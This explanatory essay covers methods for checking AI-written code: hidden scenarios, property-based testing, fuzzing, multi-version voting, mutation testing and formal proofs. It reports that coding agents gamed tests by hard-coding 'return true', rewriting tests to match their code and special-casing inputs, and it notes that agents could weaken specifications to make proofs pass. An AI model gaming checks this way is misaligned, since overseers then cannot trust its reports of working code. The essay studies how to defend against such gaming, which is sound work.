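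The StrongDM team that forbids human review began in July 2025 with ordinary tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the team's agents soon took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test that only expects `true`. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, writes that the team therefore moved to "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish and which it often stores outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team's "satisfaction" score is the share of runs that probably satisfy the user.

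The software manages people's access to other companies' online services, which would block anyone who ran thousands of tests an hour against them, so the team had agents build copies of six services, including Slack and Google Docs. According to Willison, the agents worked from the services' public documentation, and each copy had to work with the popular code libraries for connecting to the real service. The copies also let the team test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in a live service, so the tests can reach some of the error handling that ordinary tests miss.

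But if a copy differs from the real service, the software can pass every scenario and still fail for customers. The libraries provide an outside check on the copies, but only for the requests the libraries make.

McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on language models. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. The account of the method comes from the company itself, though Willison visited the team and saw working demonstrations. Neither writer reports how many faults reached customers or compares the product with software that people had reviewed.

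### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test becomes part of selection once someone changes a program because of the test's result, even if no agent has seen the test.

Suppose a program goes wrong in 200 of the 1,000 things its users do, each time for a different reason, and 100 hidden scenarios sample those things at random. About 20 scenarios fail, which correctly suggests a failure rate of 20%. If agents then repair those 20 faults, all the scenarios pass and the measured failure rate falls to zero, but users still run into the other 180 faults, so the real rate is 18%.

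Scores can mislead even if the agents learn nothing about the failures. Suppose a team has 20 versions that each handle 80% of users' tasks, with unrelated faults, and keeps the one that does best on 100 hidden scenarios. By luck alone, the winner will score about 87%.

Repeated use weakens StrongDM's scenarios in this way. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios "drive" the agents, and Willison describes agents constantly running the scenarios while they build. Hiding the scenarios still makes it harder for agents to special-case or alter them, but the satisfaction score is no longer an independent measurement. To get one, the team would need a second set of scenarios that it uses once, just before a release, and then replaces.

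Language models can write new tests easily, but some of those tests will be wrong. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reports that AgentCoder, a system that treats generated tests as correct, did worse with one model than asking that model directly for the program. Faulty code had passed trivial tests, and AgentCoder had broken correct code to make it pass incorrect tests.

Their own system evolves programs and tests together and keeps an estimate of how likely each is to be correct. Suppose a wrong program passes a valid test 20% of the time. Passing a test known to be valid then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by five. Now suppose a new test has only a 20% chance of being valid, and that correct programs pass invalid tests 10% of the time and wrong programs pass them 25% of the time. A correct program passes the new test 28% of the time and a wrong one 24%, so passing it multiplies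 the odds by only 1.17.

BACE treats the one to three examples in the task description as always correct, so that programs and generated tests don't confirm each other's mistakes. It solved 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more tasks, depending on the model, than a leading system that doesn't use generated tests. Generated tests therefore seem to help a little if the system also relies on something from outside the model, such as these examples.

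### Rules that every output must obey

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that must hold for every input, and a computer checks the rule on inputs it generates. Nobody has to work out the correct answers in advance. For a function that returns the largest of three numbers, the rule could be that the result is one of the three and is at least as large as each of them.

The faulty version that returns 0 for three negative numbers breaks this rule for about one input in eight, if positive and negative numbers are equally likely. Twenty random inputs would expose it 93% of the time, and a hundred almost certainly would. The special-casing version that nearly always returns 7 would fail almost immediately.

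The rule has to be complete. A rule that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order accepts GenProg's empty list. Another possible rule for the three numbers is that changing their order doesn't change the result, but the faulty version obeys that too. Many programs also have no simple rule. For example, it's hard to state in general what an online shop's home page should look like.

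### Breeding inputs instead of programs

Random inputs seldom reach code that runs only under a rare condition. Fuzzing, which tests a program with many generated inputs to make it fail, often improves on chance by tracking which parts of the program run. The fuzzer mutates existing inputs, keeps those that make the program take a new path, and mutates these again, much as genetic programming selects and mutates programs.

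This can be very effective against a secret code like the one planted in the imaginary shop. If the program compares the eight letters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, each correct letter opens a new path. The fuzzer then needs about 26 tries for each letter once it changes the right position, and a few thousand tries overall, even though there are 209 billion possible codes. But if the program scrambles the code before comparing it, as programs usually do with passwords, a partly correct guess takes the same path as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer has to guess blindly.

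A fuzzer can run unattended for months, but it has to be able to detect the failures it causes. Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks are easy to detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break an unwritten rule about how software should behave and rarely cause any of these failures. In the imaginary shop, a page that shows one customer another's order has such a bug, but it loads normally. Anthropic tried four ways of having language models look for logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

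### Comparing independent versions

A tester can check two programs that do the same job against each other. If their outputs differ for the same input, at least one program is wrong, and no person has to supply the correct answer. This takes the least work when the programs already exist. The computer scientist Regehr gives the example of C compilers, of which people have written dozens.

N-version programming is an older and more ambitious idea. Several teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, far fewer tests are needed to show that the system is reliable. By the 3/*N* bound, a program that passes 100,000 random tests could still fail about once in 33,000 runs, but two such programs would fail on the same run only about once in a billion. Testing a single program to that standard would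 take about three billion runs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level either.

Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, whose journal version appeared in 1986. Working separately, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms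 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of inaccuracy.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the same specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 21 (44%) failed at least once in the million further tests. The 200 tests were unlikely to catch them, because a typical faulty program failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests 92% of the time.

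Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents wrote code that computes the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Two programs with this mistake give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs doesn't expose it.

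Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. A single program averaged 387 failures, while groups of three averaged 131 across all 17,296 possible groups. But one very bad program accounts for over half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. Based on their figures, the groups that failed at all, almost a third of the total, failed on an average of about 416 inputs. Voting therefore removed isolated faults almost completely but did practically nothing about the shared one.

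*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with simpler tasks and mostly weaker models. It collected solutions to 224 contest problems from 12 models. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on extreme inputs 72% did. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% if the same model had written all five. Different prompts hardly helped. A second version is therefore a better check if it comes from a different model, but the two are still likely to share mistakes on unusual inputs, where a check would be most useful.

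### Measuring what the tests leave free

Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests rather than looking for faults in the program. It makes small edits to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail. The share that do is the mutation score. Its counterpart is mutational robustness, the share of edits that cause no test to fail.

The correct five-line program from the beginning shows how it works:

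```
m = 0
m = a
if b > m: m = b
if c > m: m = c
return m
```

| Edit | Do the four tests notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change `b > m` to `b < m` | Yes | The input 7, 2, 4 now gives 4 |
| Delete `if c > m: m = c` | Yes | The input 2, 4, 7 now gives 4 |
| Change `m = a` to `if a > m: m = a` | No | No test has three negative numbers |
| Change `b > m` to `b >= m` | No | The result is the same for every input |
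| Delete `m = 0` | No | The line has no effect |

The tests detect two of the five edits, for a score of 40%. The third edit goes undetected because a test is missing, and adding one with three negative numbers raises the score to 60%. No test can raise it further, because the last two edits never change the output. A person has to work out which undetected edits are harmless, since by Rice's theorem no tool can always do so.

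Coverage can be higher than the mutation score, which is the share of deliberate code edits that the tests catch. Nogueira and colleagues took unusual care over their tests, inspecting the edits that the tests missed and adding inputs where necessary. The tests ran 94.8% of the branches in the reference programs but caught only 86.1% of the edits, though some of the remaining edits had no effect that a test could observe.

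The unnoticed edits give an auditor a list of places where the program could behave differently without failing a test. The list includes every error handler that the tests never run, but it can't include missing code, because there is nothing to edit. Special-casing can even get a perfect score, because in the "compiler" that is really a table of test inputs, changing any answer that a test uses makes that test fail.

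Mutation testing also takes a lot of computer time, since the suite has to run again for every edit. With 10,000 edits and a suite that takes ten minutes, a single computer would need 69 days.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification replaces tests on sampled inputs with a mathematical proof. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step.

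The rule from property-based testing can serve as the specification for the largest of three numbers. This version of the program has the useless first line removed, and each comment states what must be true once its line has run:

```
m = a              # m is a
if b > m: m = b    # m is a or b, and at least as large as both
if c > m: m = c    # m is a, b or c, and at least as large as all three
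return m
```

The second comment follows from the first. If *b* is larger than *m*, then *m* becomes *b*, which is larger than *a*. Otherwise *m* doesn't change and is already at least as large as *b*. The third follows in the same way. The argument doesn't depend on particular numbers, so it covers all 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible inputs. The faulty version has no valid proof, because *m* might still be the zero it started with.

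Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Retrying is harmless here, unlike with tests, because the chance that a wrong program passes (*f* in the formula for wrong survivors) is zero, as long as "wrong" means breaking the specification.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Proofs also need maintenance. Small edits to a program could break the proofs about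 it in an earlier automatic prover, according to slides from Lean (2026).

### What one of Claude's proofs guarantees

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

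Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more small programs that pass generated inputs to some of its functions. The researchers automatically converted these fuzz tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the results guarantee that the program ends normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them, but a proof rules out a crash on every one, including any that an attacker has chosen as a secret trigger.

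While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One of them let certain inputs overflow a region of memory in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The proofs concern compiled code, so they would also cover a fault that the compiler introduced, as Thompson's did. But they apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors that few laptops or servers use, and they assume that the researchers' model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. They cover the library's functions only as the 239 small programs call them, so an application that uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

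Nobody could read all these proofs, which run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Leaving proofs unread matters less than leaving code unread, because the proof checker checks every line and a useless step in a proof does no harm. But a change to the library can invalidate its proofs, and someone then has to pay for a model to repair them and for a computer to check them again.

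A useless program can also satisfy these specifications. For example, a function that always returns 7 never crashes. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, by showing that it follows the published standard for the format, but most software has no such standard.

### Someone has to read the specification

A proof rules out only what its specification forbids. The table gives several specifications for the largest of three numbers and a wrong program that meets each one:

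| Specification | Wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The program ends without crashing | Always return 7 |
| The result is one of the three numbers | Always return *a* |
| The result is at least as large as each number | Always return the largest number the computer can store |
| The result is one of the three and at least as large as each | None |

An agent that has to produce a proof could make its job easier by weakening the specification, much as some agents alter failing tests. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) shows that a checker can approve a proof that refers to no real requirement. The study proposes an automatic check that a proof uses at least one rule from a separate specification, but a proof that uses a rule defined as always true would also pass.

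Models don't always write usable specifications, even when they keep the intended meaning. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested models on adding specifications to C programs so that an automatic tool could verify the programs. The models preserved the meaning of the main requirements 92% of the time, but only 31.4% of the programs passed verification. In 9% of cases, the models also changed what the code did, so a team should check that an agent's proof applies to the original program.

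There is a similar gap when an agent rewrites a program in a mathematical language and proves things about the rewritten version. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude do this with one of the company's products and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the product correct, since a proof holds only for its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying people are still needed, but their argument is sound.

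Specifications are usually much shorter than the code, so people may be able to read them even when they can't read the program. Theorem wants to reduce this work further. In its *lf-lean*, people define one procedure that generates a specification for each task, and machines check everything that follows. The company used it to translate material from one proof language to another, where every specification has the same form because the translation must always mean the same as the original. The crash proofs worked similarly, because every library has the same requirement not to crash.

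An online shop has its own rules about discounts, refunds and who may see which order, and no general procedure can supply them. Someone who knows the business has to read the specification and look for missing rules, because the checker can't detect them.
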